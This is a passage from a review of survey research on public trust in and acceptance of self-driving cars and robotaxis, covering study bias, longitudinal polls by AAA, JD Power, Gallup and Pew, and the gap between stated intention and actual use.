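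Researchers may also describe their results too favourably. *Empirical evidence of bias in public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, a review of acceptance research, found that 72% of studies had a more positive tone in the title and abstract than in the results. Half of the studies published their questionnaires, and the reviewers judged most of these biased, for example by leading questions or suggestive information. People with disabilities took part in only 10% of the studies. Like the positive bias in the Jian scale, leading questions may raise average scores without changing the correlations much.

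### Following the same people over time

Few studies of trust last longer than a single session. The main exception is a two-month on-road study of adaptive cruise control, summarized by Walker and colleagues. Trust levelled off only after the fifth drive and never dropped substantially, so a single-drive study would measure trust while it is still changing. But the drivers took the same route each time, and the system was driver assistance (Level 1), so the result may not apply to a robotaxi.

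*Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) compares answers over a much longer period. The foundation, set up by the motoring club AAA, surveys about 2,000 people a year, and 316 drivers happened to answer in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. They said which level of automation they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier, which measures acceptance rather than trust.

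The published percentages imply that 107 of the 316 drivers preferred Level 4 or 5 at first and 80 did later, while the number who preferred Level 2 rose from 76 to 100. These totals are a better guide than the 57% of drivers who first chose Level 4 or 5 and later chose a lower level. That figure exaggerates the change because someone who starts at Level 5 can only move down, and some people will give a different answer every time. The foundation warns that these drivers don't necessarily represent the country.

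### From intention to actual use

Most studies of acceptance measure attitudes and stated intentions as a substitute for whether people will ride, which is what companies and regulators want to know. A direct test would be to ask people about their trust and intentions just before a robotaxi service opens, then check a year later who had taken a ride. No published study seems to have done this.

Trust is probably linked less strongly to use of self-driving cars than to the intention to use them. In Wiefel's results, trust correlates with intention at 0.52. If intention correlates with use at 0.5, and trust affects use only through intention, trust will correlate with use at 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.26. Trust would share about 7% of its variation with use, compared with 27% with intention. The 0.5 is an assumption, and the actual correlation could be lower in a city with few self-driving cars or high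 fares.

Some evidence from driver assistance suggests that people who have a system don't always use it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety cites several studies in which drivers often switched off Level 2 systems or stopped using them. It lists trust, perceived risk, driving style and ease of use as possible reasons.

People can also become more willing to use a service while their opinion of it worsens. In YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*, Americans' general impression of Waymo declined during 2026 while consideration, roughly the share of people who would think of using it, rose faster. Consideration may have risen because more people live where they can book a ride, or because more see it as a practical option despite their doubts. Neither score measures trust, but the difference suggests that a favourable answer to one question doesn't guarantee favourable answers to others.

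### Ten years of polls

AAA has surveyed American drivers about self-driving cars every year since 2016. The 2016 and 2017 results come from Augusta Free Press' *American drivers conflicted about self-driving cars*, and the next figure in the table comes from AAA (2019). Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* gives the figures for 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 figure comes from AAA.

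The market research company JD Power tracks a different measure, a 100-point index that combines comfort with fully automated vehicles and intention to buy one. The index values in the table come from JD Power's *Stakes are High and Consumer Confidence is Fragile for Automated Vehicles* (2023) and *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026).

| Year | Afraid to ride (AAA) | Confidence index (JD Power) |
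|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 75% | – |
| 2017 | About 75% | – |
| 2019 | 71% | – |
| 2021 | – | 42 |
| 2022 | 55% | 39 |
| 2023 | 68% | 37 |
| 2024 | 66% | 39 |
| 2025 | About 60% | – |
| 2026 | – | 39 |

Fear of self-driving cars fell between 2016 and 2025, but not steadily. It rose 13 points between 2022 and 2023, about as much as it fell over the whole period. Two surveys a year apart could therefore find quite different average attitudes even with identical questions, and in a meta-analysis that compares countries, a difference between survey years could look like a cultural difference.

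Trust seems to have moved in two directions. The share of Americans who told AAA they would trust the technology rose from 9% in 2024 to 13% in 2025. In the foundation's survey, trust in Levels 4 and 5 to prevent a crash fell between 2019 and 2025, while trust in Level 2 rose. Both results can be right, because the foundation tested for a steady trend over seven years, a test that can miss a recovery at the end. It also showed respondents a video about the levels of automation first, and analysed only licensed drivers who said they understood at least something about them.

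More people can also come to expect driverless cars without more people wanting one. *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* (James) compares Gallup polls from 2018 and October 2025. The share of Americans who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%, but the share who would own or lease one stayed at 19%. The share who thought that roads with only driverless cars would be safest fell from 18% to 13%.

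A poll reported on 1 October 2026 is more hopeful for the industry. Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, wrote that Americans may be warming to self-driving cars, although many aren't ready to give up the wheel completely. Openness to robotaxis is a form of acceptance, so it could grow without any rise in trust. One poll is also weak evidence of a lasting change, given how far AAA's figures have swung.

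### Do answers about imagined cars still apply?

Wiefel searched for studies in June 2019, and Zhang et al., Kaye et al., and Gopinath and Narayanamurthy published their meta-analyses in 2021 and 2022. Nearly all the people in the pooled studies had to imagine the car. Most Americans still do, since only 5% of adults told Pew Research Center in February 2026 that they had ridden in a driverless car. Gallup found 10% four months earlier, probably because some respondents counted cars with driver assistance. Even in Los Angeles, where Waymo operates, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 county residents had recently used a driverless ride service.

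The early surveys are therefore less out of date than the spread of robotaxis might suggest, but people's idea of a self-driving car has changed. In JD Power's surveys, 43% of consumers correctly identified full automation in 2024 and 58% in 2026. Since fewer than half could do so in 2024, many earlier respondents were probably rating some other kind of car. Such confusion adds random error, which would make the older correlations weaker than the true ones.

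The effect of riding in a driverless car is less certain. Pew found that 40% of riders would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of non-riders. If riding caused the whole gap, and a quarter of adults had ridden, the national figure would rise from 7% to about 14%. If the gap existed only because people who were already comfortable chose to ride, the figure would stay at 7%.

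Trust in robotaxis also depends on the task, which a single trust score can't show. In JD Power's 2026 survey, 54% of consumers had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31% to transport children. InsideEVs similarly reports that about 30% of respondents in Waymo's service areas would let their own children ride in a robotaxi. Two surveys could therefore reach opposite conclusions about trust if one asked about deliveries and the other about school runs.

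Repeated polls, such as the one of San Francisco's voters, track average attitudes but don't measure how different factors relate to trust. No team seems to have measured the predictors of trust in the same city before and after robotaxis arrived. Researchers could do this fairly cheaply by repeating an old questionnaire word for word.

Studies of trust need to distinguish between today's cars and future ones. According to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most Londoners feel uncomfortable with the cars but tend to believe that they will one day be as safe as cars with human drivers. Many early studies asked about a vehicle respondents might use in the future, and a person could reasonably trust that vehicle but still refuse a ride today.
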